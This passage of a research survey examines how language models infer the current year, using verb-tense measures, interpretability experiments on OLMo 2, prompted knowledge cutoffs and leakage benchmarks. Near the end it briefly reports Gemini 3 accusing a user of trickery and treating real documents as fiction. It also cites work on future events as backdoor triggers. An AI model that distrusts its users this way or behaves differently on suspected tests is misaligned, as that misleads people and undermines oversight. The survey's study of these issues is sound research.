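| Model | Training data end | Associative year | Year and month | Perplexity method |
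|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | Sep 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 | Mar 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Sep 2020 | 2019 | Jul 2020 | Mar 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Sep 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 | Mar 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | Sep 2020 | 2019 | Nov 2020 | Mar 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | 2022 | Jan 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 | Jan 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | Jun 2023 | 2021 | Jan 2023 | Jun 2019 |
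| OLMo 2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2023 | Jan 2024 | Oct 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Dec 2023 | 2024 | Jan 2029 | Sep 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | Apr 2023 | Nov 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | Apr 2023 | May 2019 |

The associative year is off by 0.85 years on average, and the perplexity method by 2.71 years. Adding the month reduces the average error only to 0.75 years, because it gives January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B, five years after that model's data end. Without that model, the average error would be under five months.

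Van Adrichem and colleagues don't explain this failure. "In 2024 January there" is an unusual word order in English, so the model may have had little similar text to learn from, but OLMo 2 1B handled the same prompts well. Someone applying the measure to a model with an unknown cutoff could still have noticed the problem, because the version without months gave 2024. It makes sense to run both versions and distrust the result if they disagree.

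The perplexity method does worse partly because it has a different purpose. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used it to find which version of a source a model's weights match best. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and equals e raised to the average loss per token. Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the opening of each version and averaged the results by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

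This date can be years before the end of the training data, because web collections contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles. RedPajama's data include a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the training set are earlier versions, so the effective cutoff is in mid-2019. That date is useful for judging how outdated a model's encyclopedia facts are, but not for estimating when the data end.

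The advantage of the tense method therefore depends on the data. Pythia, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, which includes the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times and has a smaller share of web text. On those five models, the perplexity method is off by 6 months and the associative year by about 5. On the other eight, the errors are about 49 and 13.5 months. The table may slightly understate the perplexity method's error on the Pythia models, which were trained on a version of the Pile without the repeated copies. Cheng and colleagues report an earlier effective cutoff for that version, but van Adrichem and colleagues took their figures from a plot that appears to show the standard version.

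Old text distorts the tense comparison less because the comparison is made separately for each year. The frequency of "In 2008 there were" in the training data has no direct effect on whether "was" or "will" is more common after "In 2023 there". The result for 2023 depends on how much of the text about that year was written before it ended and how much afterward. When a year is close to the cutoff, people have had little time to write about it in the past tense. Present and future forms may therefore outnumber past ones even for the last year or two that the data cover, which could also explain why the associative year is earlier than the cutoff in eight of the 13 models and later in only one.

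The sample of 13 models has limited variety. Five of the models share one collection of text, three belong to the Llama 3 family and two are versions of OLMo 2. Every model's cutoff is in 2020 or 2023.

Estimates are still useful because developers don't always publish a cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026), which compares how language models come up with research ideas, lists the cutoffs of the six models it tested. The developer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reports no cutoff, so the paper uses an outside audit's estimate of December 2024. The developer's documents for DeepSeek-V4-Flash point to about May 2025, while the same audit estimates July 2025.

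The tense and perplexity methods require a model's next-token probabilities, which the developers of closed models often withhold. *LLMLagBench* (2025) avoids this by estimating the cutoff from a model's answers. It counts refusals separately, since a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events may still have data on them. It also finds that many models have several partial cutoffs, which correspond to different phases of training, so a single date is too simple a description of them.

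### How training text sets the associative year

OLMo 2 is convenient for studying where the associative year comes from, because its pre-training data are public and change between the two stages. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled text from each stage and counted verbs in two ways. For the strict count, they looked for the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. For the loose count, they looked for "in [year]" and any of the verbs in the same sentence. They then applied the definition of the associative current year, using the counts in place of a model's probabilities.

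| Source | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of year and verb in one sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

All four shift to a later year in stage 2. In checkpoints saved during training, the models' associative year stays between 2020 and 2022 throughout stage 1 and at 2023 or 2024 throughout stage 2, and post-training doesn't change it. The timing suggests that the text introduced in stage 2 caused the shift.

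The researchers also compared the whole curves, not only the crossing points. They used cross-entropy, which is lower when the model's tense probabilities for each year are closer to the counts. Their baseline was the overall proportion of past to future verbs, ignoring the year. The counts for individual years matched the models better than this baseline in every comparison, by 0.12 to 0.42. The improvement was smaller after stage 2 than after stage 1.

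Simple counts thus predict the associative year fairly well. They don't prove that the model learned it from these particular phrases, because a newer collection of text differs in many other ways that could also shift the tenses. One could test this by changing only the tenses in sentences that mention a year and training on the edited text.

### Asking the model for the year

The declarative measurement uses ten direct requests. Pre-trained models tend to continue a text rather than answer a question, so they get openings such as "Today, the year is". Post-trained models get instructions such as "As of today, what is the year?" The experimenter takes the most probable token at each step and records the year produced for each request. The declarative current year is the average of these years, rounded to the nearest whole number.

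The average can be misleading without its standard deviation. If five answers were 2000 and five were 2020, the declarative year would be 2010, which the model never gave. Van Adrichem and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each year it produced.

| OLMo 2 version | Declarative year | Standard deviation | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B after stage 1 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
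| 7B after stage 1 | 2016 | 3.7 | 5.0% |
| 1B after stage 2 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 7B after stage 2 | 2016 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 1B after SFT | 2023 | 0.0 | 60.0% |
| 7B after SFT | 2023 | 0.0 | 52.5% |

Before SFT, the answers vary and their average is far from 2023. After SFT, every answer is 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. Later post-training steps change the answers little.

Part of the contrast may come from the prompts. One of the openings for pre-trained models is "Write a story. Story: The year is", and stories can take place in any year. The matching instruction specifies a story that starts with the current year, so a fictional year fits less well. But several of the other openings also call for the current year, and wording alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in probability.

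SFT could affect the answer by teaching the model to follow instructions or by exposing it to text that mentions recent years. To separate these effects, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The only year this model gave was 2021, with an average probability of 19 percent. A control model fine-tuned on the full data gave 2023, with 47.5 percent. So examples without years are enough to make the answers consistent, while the years in the data help determine which year the model states. When the researchers shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data, the stated year shifted with them.

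### A single direction that links the year to the verb

The two measures could still use one stored value for the present. To find out, van Adrichem and colleagues examined how OLMo 2 7B computes each of them. For the verb, they used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

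Ordinary activation patching replaces the entire activation at a token, along with whatever else it contains. Distributed alignment search replaces only the part that lies within a small subspace, and it learns from examples which subspace to use. If the subspace is a single direction r of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h(base) + (r·h(source) − r·h(base)) r

The base is the run the experimenter changes, and the source is the run that supplies the new value. Suppose activations had only two entries and r were (0.6, 0.8). If the base prompt "In 1950, there" gave (3, 1) and the source prompt "In 2100, there" gave (0, 5), their values along r would be 2.6 and 4. The patch would add the difference, 1.4, times r to the base activation, giving (3.84, 2.12). This new activation has the source's value along r and the base's value at right angles to r.

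Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the direction matters. The network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Each of its two units mixes the inputs, so replacing one unit's value can give the wrong output. After Geiger and colleagues rotated the coordinates by 20 degrees, each coordinate held exactly one input, and replacing a coordinate's value gave the correct output.

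To learn r, the experimenter patches many pairs of prompts and adjusts r after each batch so that the output moves toward the verb that fits the source year. The model's weights stay fixed. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the patch produces the expected result.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used 20,480 pairs to learn the direction and 1,024 to test it, with years from 1000 to 4000. They kept only prompts where the model already chose the right tense. They repeated the search at every token and layer and found that, at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22, a single direction controls the tense. Exchanging one number in the activation there is usually enough to change "was" to "will" or the reverse.

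Several controls show how specific this direction is. The table gives the accuracy at some of the layers in percent.

| Layer | Random direction | Words instead of years | Numbers in arithmetic | Prompt in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 100 | 74 |
| 8 | 14 | 1 | 91 | 67 |
| 12 | 14 | 2 | 87 | 61 |
| 16 | 14 | 46 | 72 | 51 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 35 | 39 |
| 22 | 14 | 39 | 35 | 39 |
| 26 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 26 |

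A random direction scores 14 percent, which is exactly the share of pairs in which both years call for the same tense, so it has no effect. The learned direction also works to some extent when the prompt is in capitals and the model must choose between "WAS" and "WILL", so it doesn't depend on particular output tokens. Values taken from phrases such as "In summary there" mostly don't change the verb.

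The direction does work with numbers that aren't dates. In the early layers, the value from "50 * 2 + 1066 is" has nearly the same effect as the value from the year 1066, as expected, since the activation at the last digit contains little information about the surrounding text yet. The effect fades in later layers, and van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the direction becomes specific to dates there. But all nine arithmetic prompts they list end in a number between 1066 and 2001, so the test covers only numbers that look like past years. Adding sums that end in 2100 or 3500 would show whether such numbers can also produce "will".

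They also ran the search on an untrained copy of the model and got 0 percent. This control matters because Geiger and colleagues found that the method can appear to succeed in a random network if the network is large enough. But the control is easy to pass here, because an untrained language model would hardly ever predict one of the five verbs, with or without a patch.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises a more serious objection. A learned direction can combine two components, one that varies with the year but doesn't affect later layers, and another that can affect later layers but is normally inactive. Patching along this direction activates the second component, which changes the output by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. Controls that use random directions or untrained models can't rule this out.

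In a separate experiment, Van Adrichem and colleagues set the attention or MLP output at one token to zero across five consecutive layers and measured how much the balance between past and future verbs changed. Across 70 prompts, the largest changes came from zeroing early layers at the year's tokens and late layers at the end of the prompt. This method doesn't depend on a learned direction, and its results agree with the patching results about where the information is. The researchers compare the process to factual recall, in which a model retrieves an attribute of a named entity, with the year as the entity and the tense as the attribute.

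The experiment can't show whether the direction represents a scale of years or only a label that marks a year as past or future, because 1950 and 2010 both call for "was". Even a successful search can mislead about what has been found. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, but it turned out to contain only the identities of the two words.

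The range of years is also a limitation. If the years are spread evenly between 1000 and 4000, fewer than 2 percent are within 25 years of 2023, so a direction that only separated numbers well below 2000 from numbers well above it would score highly. The search shows that a single direction can control the tense, but not that this direction places the present at a particular year.

### The search for a route to the stated year

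A prompt that asks for the current year contains no year to swap with one from another prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead set attention and MLP outputs to zero, as before, and measured the effect on the first digits of the year, such as "202". The last digit would have been less informative because the model has already output the decade by that point.

They used four forms of the request: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". Each form had ten variants that began with two examples, such as the dates of the Moon landing and the iPhone announcement. Variants of the same form gave similar results, but the tokens and layers that mattered differed between forms. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because language models direct a lot of attention to the first token of any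 text, so disturbing it affects how they process the rest.

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no consistent mechanism produces the stated year, and that the stated year doesn't depend on the mechanism that links years to tenses. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they traced the verb tense with essentially one sentence pattern and the stated year with four. The tense direction also became less accurate when the only change they made was to put the prompt in capitals.

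The choice of model may also be a problem. The researchers call it OLMo 2 7B, the name they use elsewhere for the pre-trained version, and putting examples before a question is a common way to get an answer from a pre-trained model. If they used that version, they looked for the mechanism before SFT had given the model a consistent answer. Repeating the test on the fine-tuned model, with several wordings for both tasks, would make the comparison fairer.

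### Two tests based on facts

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two possible signs of an assumed present other than verb tense and direct requests. Both depend on the model's factual knowledge, and neither recovered the cutoff.

In the test with named events in place of years, OLMo 2 favored the past tense even for future events, and SFT made the past tense more dominant. The list of prompts limits what this result can show. For unexpected events, the training text contains only the past tense, because nobody wrote "During the storming of the US Capitol by Trump supporters, there will be" beforehand. Of the seven prompts about events after 2023, one concerns the release of a DeepSeek model, which OLMo 2's data could not have mentioned. Another, about the election campaign "won by Trump" in 2024, is identical to the prompt for 2016. That leaves five events that people could have written about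 in advance, including the Olympic Games in Paris, Milan and Los Angeles.

The other was the test with questions about the "most recent" holder or host. The researchers worked out which years each answer would fit. For instance, naming PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics implies that the present is between 2018 and 2021. The implied years were scattered, and the pre-trained models mostly gave outdated answers. After SFT, the models declined to answer 54 percent of the questions and invented an answer to only 5 percent. The share of current answers rose from 4 to 25 percent.

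Llama 2 also gives outdated answers, as OLMo 2 does. *Set the Clock* (2024) built a set of 20,000 questions whose answers change from year to year, and found that Llama 2, with training data up to 2022, mostly gave answers that fitted earlier years, such as 2019. These answers resemble the perplexity results more than the tense results, as we would expect if the answers and the perplexity results both reflect how often each version of a fact appears in the training text.

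### What this means for dates that a probe can decode

Probes can recover the release dates of songs and books from Llama 2, so a model might be expected to use a named event's date when it chooses a tense. The event test does not show whether OLMo 2 failed to recall the dates or recalled them without using them to choose the tense, and van Adrichem and colleagues report no probe for those dates. The wording of the phrases may also have favored the past tense strongly enough to outweigh the date.

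The methods described so far could distinguish these possibilities. A probe at the end of "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina" would show whether 2026 can be decoded there. The experimenter could then take the value along the year-to-tense direction from "In 2026, there" and insert it at the end of the Olympics phrase. If the verb changed to "will", that would imply that the later layers can use such a value after an event name, but that the model doesn't normally supply it. If the verb stayed in the past tense, the wording might be the cause, or the direction might only work at the tokens of a written year.

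A decodable date also doesn't guarantee that a model connects facts to dates reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Achieve a Consistent Temporal Representation of Facts*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) combined 2,003 popular facts with correct and incorrect dates (years, months or days) to make 521,000 statements. They found that models have trouble representing such facts consistently, which a probe fitted to one date per name would not reveal.

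Some findings about the assumed present also rest on fewer models than others. The evidence for the associative year comes from 13 pre-trained models with up to 20 billion weights, but almost everything about its origin and about the stated year comes from OLMo 2 1B and 7B, which share most of their training data. The internal experiments used only the 7B model, whose year-and-month estimate was five years off. All the prompts were in English, and many languages mark tense differently or not at all.

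OLMo 2 is also unusual in that its pre-training data end in 2023 and 2023 is the most common year in its fine-tuning data. The year implied by its verb tenses could therefore match the year it states even if the two are unrelated. If a model were pre-trained on data up to 2023 and fine-tuned on example answers from 2025, we would expect its verb tenses to imply a present of about 2023 and the model to state that it is 2025.

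## Testing how the prompt changes the year the model assumes

The year a model learns to treat as the present soon goes out of date after training ends, so developers often put the current date in the prompt. A prompt can also imply the date, for example by including a news report about an event after the training cutoff. A stated date is easier to test because the experimenter knows exactly which year the model should assume.

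### Stating the year in the system prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues used the system prompt "The current year is [target year]" with 351 target years, every year from 1900 to 2250. For each target, they measured the declarative current year (the year the model states when asked) and the associative current year (the year at which its verb tenses switch). They counted a measurement as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

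They tested two versions of OLMo 2 1B, one fine-tuned with ordinary SFT and the other with SFT using the system prompt "The current year is 2023".

| | Ordinary SFT | SFT with a dated system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative year correct | 50.7% | 94.6% |
| Average error of the declarative year | 6.82 years | 0.45 years |
| Associative year correct | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The dated prompt used in fine-tuning always gave the same year, yet the model learned to state whatever year a new prompt contained. Its verb tenses hardly changed to match that year. The 1.7 percent is six of the 351 targets, and the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

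Counting only exact matches can hide smaller shifts, so it helps to look at the years themselves. The researchers list eight targets, and for each one, both versions of the model had the same associative year.

| Year in the prompt | 1988 | 2005 | 2008 | 2017 | 2029 | 2041 | 2058 | 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative year | 2022 | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | 2029 | 2024 | 2030 | 2023 |

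A straight line fitted to the seven targets up to 2058 rises by about 0.14 years for each year added to the date in the prompt, so the prompt has only a small effect on the tenses.

Even the exact match at 2029 is less impressive than it looks. Van Adrichem and colleagues also compared the whole tense curve with an ideal one, in which the past tense gets all of the probability before the target year and none from then on. Their measure is

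cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct tense in year y)

where N is the number of years. If the logarithms are natural, a model that gave both tenses equal probability in every year would score 0.69, and lower is better. With 2029 as the target, the version trained with a dated prompt scored 0.91. It must have favored the wrong tense for some other years, even though the switch came at the right one.

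Other models responded differently. The table shows how often each measure matched the target, in percent.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
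| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

(The same table in the paper gives 94.0 and 2.0 percent for the OLMo 2 1B version with a dated prompt, slightly different from the figures in its text.)

Qwen3.5 27B has the highest associative score of all the models tested. A stated date evidently can change a model's verb tenses, although the shift was exact for only about half of the targets. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, because the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 do far worse than the 2B version. The associative year matched the target more often than the declarative year did in two models. Some of the low declarative scores may be due to the scoring method, which rounds the average of ten answers. If nine answers are right and the tenth is six years off, the rounded average misses the target.

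### What a correct answer about the date leaves open

When the system prompt states the year, a model can answer "What year is it?" by copying. Working out someone's age or deciding whether a deadline has passed takes more than copying, so a correct answer about the year is weak evidence that the rest of the model's output will fit the stated date. A better test adds questions whose answers depend on the date but don't appear in the prompt.

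The verb-tense prompt is an unusual example of such a question because a sentence that begins "In 1995 there" could come from a text written at any time. A model might reasonably continue it in the past tense even when the system prompt gives the year as 1988, so failing on tense doesn't prove that the model would also get an age wrong.

In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Walat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to ordinary use. They asked six models which year it was and used each model's answer to rewrite the dates in 3,000 questions about the news. For a model that gave the year as 2024, "in 2019" became "5 years ago". All the models could do the subtraction when asked directly, but with the relative dates they wrongly answered between 28 and 50 percent of the questions they had got right with the original dates.

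Llama 3.1 8B lost 50 percent of its correct answers with the relative date and 48 percent with no date, so the relative date did not help it. GPT-4 lost 30 percent with the relative date and 47 percent with no date. Some of the loss may come from the rewording itself, because the comparison counts answers that became wrong but not those that became right.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) suggests why the effect of a year written in a question may not carry over to other answers. The researchers gave four models with 7 to 8 billion weights prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They blocked attention to the year from different parts of the prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The probability fell when they blocked attention from the subject's name in the early and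 middle layers, and when they blocked it from the last token from the middle layers onward. The year thus reaches the answer by two routes, one through the representation of the subject and one directly.

They then patched the activation at the end of the subject's name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. This raised the score of the answer for the first year, lowered the score of the answer for the second, and had little effect on answers for other years. To test whether the patch carried a general signal for the year, they used other subjects to estimate the effect of the same change of year. This shared component reproduced at most about a quarter of the patch's effect. Most of what the year changes is therefore specific to the person or organization, and the model has to compute it separately for each one.

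This fits the finding that a date can affect one answer and not another, but doesn't fully explain it. The year in these prompts is the one the question is about, and nothing identifies it as the current year. The researchers also kept only questions that the models answered correctly.

### Asking the model to ignore what happened later

Past events can be used to test how well a model forecasts only if the model doesn't use its knowledge of how they turned out. One inexpensive approach is a prompted knowledge cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the model's knowledge ended on an earlier date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B with three sets of questions.

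| Questions | Example | Answer that fits the cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 675 on facts | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| 303 on word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| 689 on indirect consequences | When were the Tokyo Olympics held? (cutoff 2018) | 2020, as planned | 19.2% |

The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021, but the model has to disregard the pandemic to answer as if it were 2018.

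These percentages need different baselines. The questions on facts and consequences offered two options, and success meant that the cutoff instruction changed the model's choice. Guessing would succeed about half the time, so a rate of 19.2 percent means the models mostly still chose the real outcome. For word meanings, any shift toward the older definition, however small, counted as success. Random changes in wording might well produce such a shift half the time, so 70 percent is a modest result.

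Models trained to reason before answering did much better on indirect consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 percent and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53 percent, depending on the wording of the instruction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 12 to 20 percent.

In the follow-up *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same questions and one of the same instructions, but GPT-4o's success rate on indirect consequences was 57 percent instead of 14. They kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, and they may have presented the options differently. Whatever the reason, the 14 percent figure is not a stable property of GPT-4o.

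Asai and colleagues also tried asking the model for a short statement before its answer. For questions on indirect consequences, the table gives the percentage where the model chose the answer that fits the cutoff.

| Model | Instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | Model first restates its cutoff | Model restates its cutoff, then recalls dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
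| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 |

Restating the cutoff helped all three models, but step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up events from after the cutoff, which then influence the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 did well, but their developers had trained them to reason at length, whereas here the prompt only added a sentence. Written reasoning probably helps only if it leaves out events after the cutoff.

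In their other test, they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set from zero to nine years before the event. With the basic instruction, the success rate rose from 67 percent at zero years to 75 percent at nine. With both kinds of statement, it was about 90 percent throughout. But the right answer was "No" in every condition, so a model that just became more likely to say "No" would also do well. The test should also include events from before the cutoff, for which the right answer is still "Yes".

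Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, a benchmark presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, first check that a model knows the later fact. Without that check, a model might appear to obey the cutoff only because it had nothing to reveal. One task asks for the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, while the prompt sets today's date a week, a month or a year before it. The only valid response is to decline. These are the percentages of questions for which models gave the real date, even though the prompt told them not to use later information:

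| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |

Leakage is highest when the event is close to the cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of precision about dates. That can't be the whole explanation here, because a model that leaks has just given a date later than the "today" in its prompt. The wording may be partly responsible, since a question about when a ship ran aground presupposes that it did. The dataset may also contain errors, since the paper's printed example about the *Costa Concordia* sets the date to January 28, 2012, about two weeks after the accident.

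Models' imprecise knowledge of dates better explains the results of another task, in which they list notable research papers published in a given year before a cutoff in that year. Depending on the model and prompt, 39 to 86 percent of the real papers listed had appeared after the cutoff. The task requires knowing roughly when in the year each paper came out, and Walat and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 27 to 75 percent when they asked models to date events to the day instead of the year.

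A low leakage rate can also come from useless answers. In the benchmark's stock-price task, telling GPT-4o not to use later information reduced its leakage from 87 to 7 percent, while the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491 dollars. The model had stopped giving the real price, but it wasn't making a sensible forecast from the earlier date either. All the models in this comparison date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

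### Dates that the prompt only implies

A document without a date can still reveal roughly when it was written, for example by mentioning who holds an office, a well-known person's age or a program's version number. If it reports an event the model has no information about, the event may have happened after the training cutoff, though this doesn't indicate how long after. The software around a model can also reveal the date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that system prompts and other surrounding text can leak later information even when the developer's stated cutoff is correct.

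A detail in a document can change the year the model assumes only if the model infers a date from it and then treats that date as the present. An experimenter can test the first step by asking the model when the document was written, and the second by asking it for the current year and checking which verb tenses it uses. The control is the same document with the detail replaced by one from an earlier year.

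In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested how well models infer dates in questions about the past. They replaced explicit dates with phrases such as "when Barack Obama was the president", and all 15 models became less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80 to 75 percent, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 48 to 28 percent. Models can therefore use implied dates, but less reliably than written ones, especially if the models are small.

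Zhu and colleagues also gave models a paragraph from the wrong time. For a question about who was US president in July 2007, the paragraph described the election of November 2024. Paragraphs about a later time than the question lowered accuracy by an average of 48 percent across five models, compared with 18 percent for outdated paragraphs with questions about the present. When the researchers removed the dates from the later paragraphs, the share of questions for which GPT-4o gave the paragraph's answer rose from 15 to 40 percent. So the model used written dates to judge whether a paragraph was relevant, and judged less well from the remaining content alone.

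A model may also recognize a date without treating it as the present. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on November 18, 2025, and that its replies rejected the claim that it was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet access at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery, but accepted the date once it could search the web.

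The released version behaved similarly with documents. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a conversation in which the model was asked to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The summary of its reasoning described the task as a fictional scenario set in 2025. The model had evidently picked up the date from the material but classified it as fiction. These are individual conversations, and they don't show whether the cause was the age of the training data or something in post-training that made the model treat unfamiliar claims as doubtful.

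### Recognizing events from after the training cutoff

A model can infer from an unfamiliar event that time has passed only if it processes that event differently from a familiar one. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) reported that language models can distinguish past events from those after their training cutoff, and that probes on their activations do so with about 90 percent accuracy.

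Such a probe could be detecting at least three different things. The activations might contain an estimate of the event's date, or they might indicate only that the model has no memory of the event. The probe might also be picking up topics and names that became more common in the later period, which would require only the words themselves. This last possibility is serious because Garg found that spelling alone predicts the dates of news headlines fairly well.

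Refusals don't establish where a model's training data end. In *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of questions about notable events, accuracy fell and refusals rose for events from 2023 to 2025, near or after most of the models' cutoffs. But one of the models, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often for events well before its cutoff. A model's own statement of its cutoff is no better as evidence. *LLMLagBench* estimated from Grok-4's answers that its training data run to at least late 2024, although the model gave its cutoff as November 2023.

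A test can avoid refusals by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and several models, each trained only on text up to a fixed date. The descriptions become harder to predict around each model's cutoff, starting shortly before it. In a separate test of whether the models recall the events, the paper leaves out every description that contains a four-digit year, because the year alone could reveal the answer.

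A rise after the cutoff may still have other causes, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures how large they can be. It examines a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840, using histories that were compiled later and narrate events year by year. The basic quantity is surprisal, another name for a model's loss on a text. To allow for some passages being harder for any model, the paper divides by the surprisal h of a modern reference model:

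r = h(model) / h(reference)

For events after 1840, r was 1.38 times as high as for events up to 1820. But r also rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.20 in other models trained on older text, whether or not that text ends in 1840. The factor was 1.09 even for a model whose training data include the test history. About a quarter of the 38 percent rise could therefore come from changes in subject or language unrelated to the cutoff.

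Probes for future events need similar controls. The table sets out what each explanation predicts for three of them.

| Control | If the probe reads dates | If it reads unfamiliarity | If it reads topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled event after the cutoff that people wrote about in advance, such as the 2028 Olympics | Classed as future | Classed as past | Classed like earlier Olympics |
| An invented event with details that place it in the 1990s | Classed as past | Classed as future | Classed like real events on the same subject |
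| A new probe fitted to a false cutoff, two years too early | Still accurate | Much less accurate | Still accurate if the topics had changed by then |

The invented-event test best separates dates from unfamiliarity, provided the invented event is described in the same style and tense as the real ones. The false-cutoff test is the easiest to run because it only requires relabeling events the experimenter already has. If the probe turns out to detect unfamiliarity, it can't measure how much time has passed since the cutoff, because events from one month and ten years after it would both be unfamiliar.

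## Changing a model's period by changing its weights

Adding a date to the prompt barely changes the verb tenses most models use, and it leaves their weights unchanged. Further training changes the weights and could in principle shift a model's facts, vocabulary, verb tenses and stated year together. Whether it does depends largely on the content of the new training text, because text from another year differs in its subjects and wording as well as its dates.

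### Subtracting one model from another

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, introduced the time vector, the difference that fine-tuning on one period's text makes to a model's weights:

τ(t) = θ(t) − θ(pre)

Here θ(pre) is the list of all the weights of a pre-trained model, and θ(t) is the same list after fine-tuning only on text from period t. Adding τ(t) to θ(pre) gives θ(t). By contrast, experimenters add an era direction to the activations while the model runs. *TARDIS* (2025) uses this kind of steering to adapt models to other periods without changing their weights.

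An invented model with three weights shows how to compare time vectors. Its original weights are (1.0, 2.0, −1.0).

| Fine-tuning text | New weights | Time vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | (1.3, 2.4, −1.0) | (0.3, 0.4, 0) |
| 2013 | (1.4, 2.3, −1.0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0) |
| 2016 | (1.4, 2.0, −0.7) | (0.4, 0, 0.3) |

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Every vector in the table has length 0.5, so the similarity between 2012 and 2013 is (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96, and the similarity between 2012 and 2016 is 0.12/0.25 = 0.48.

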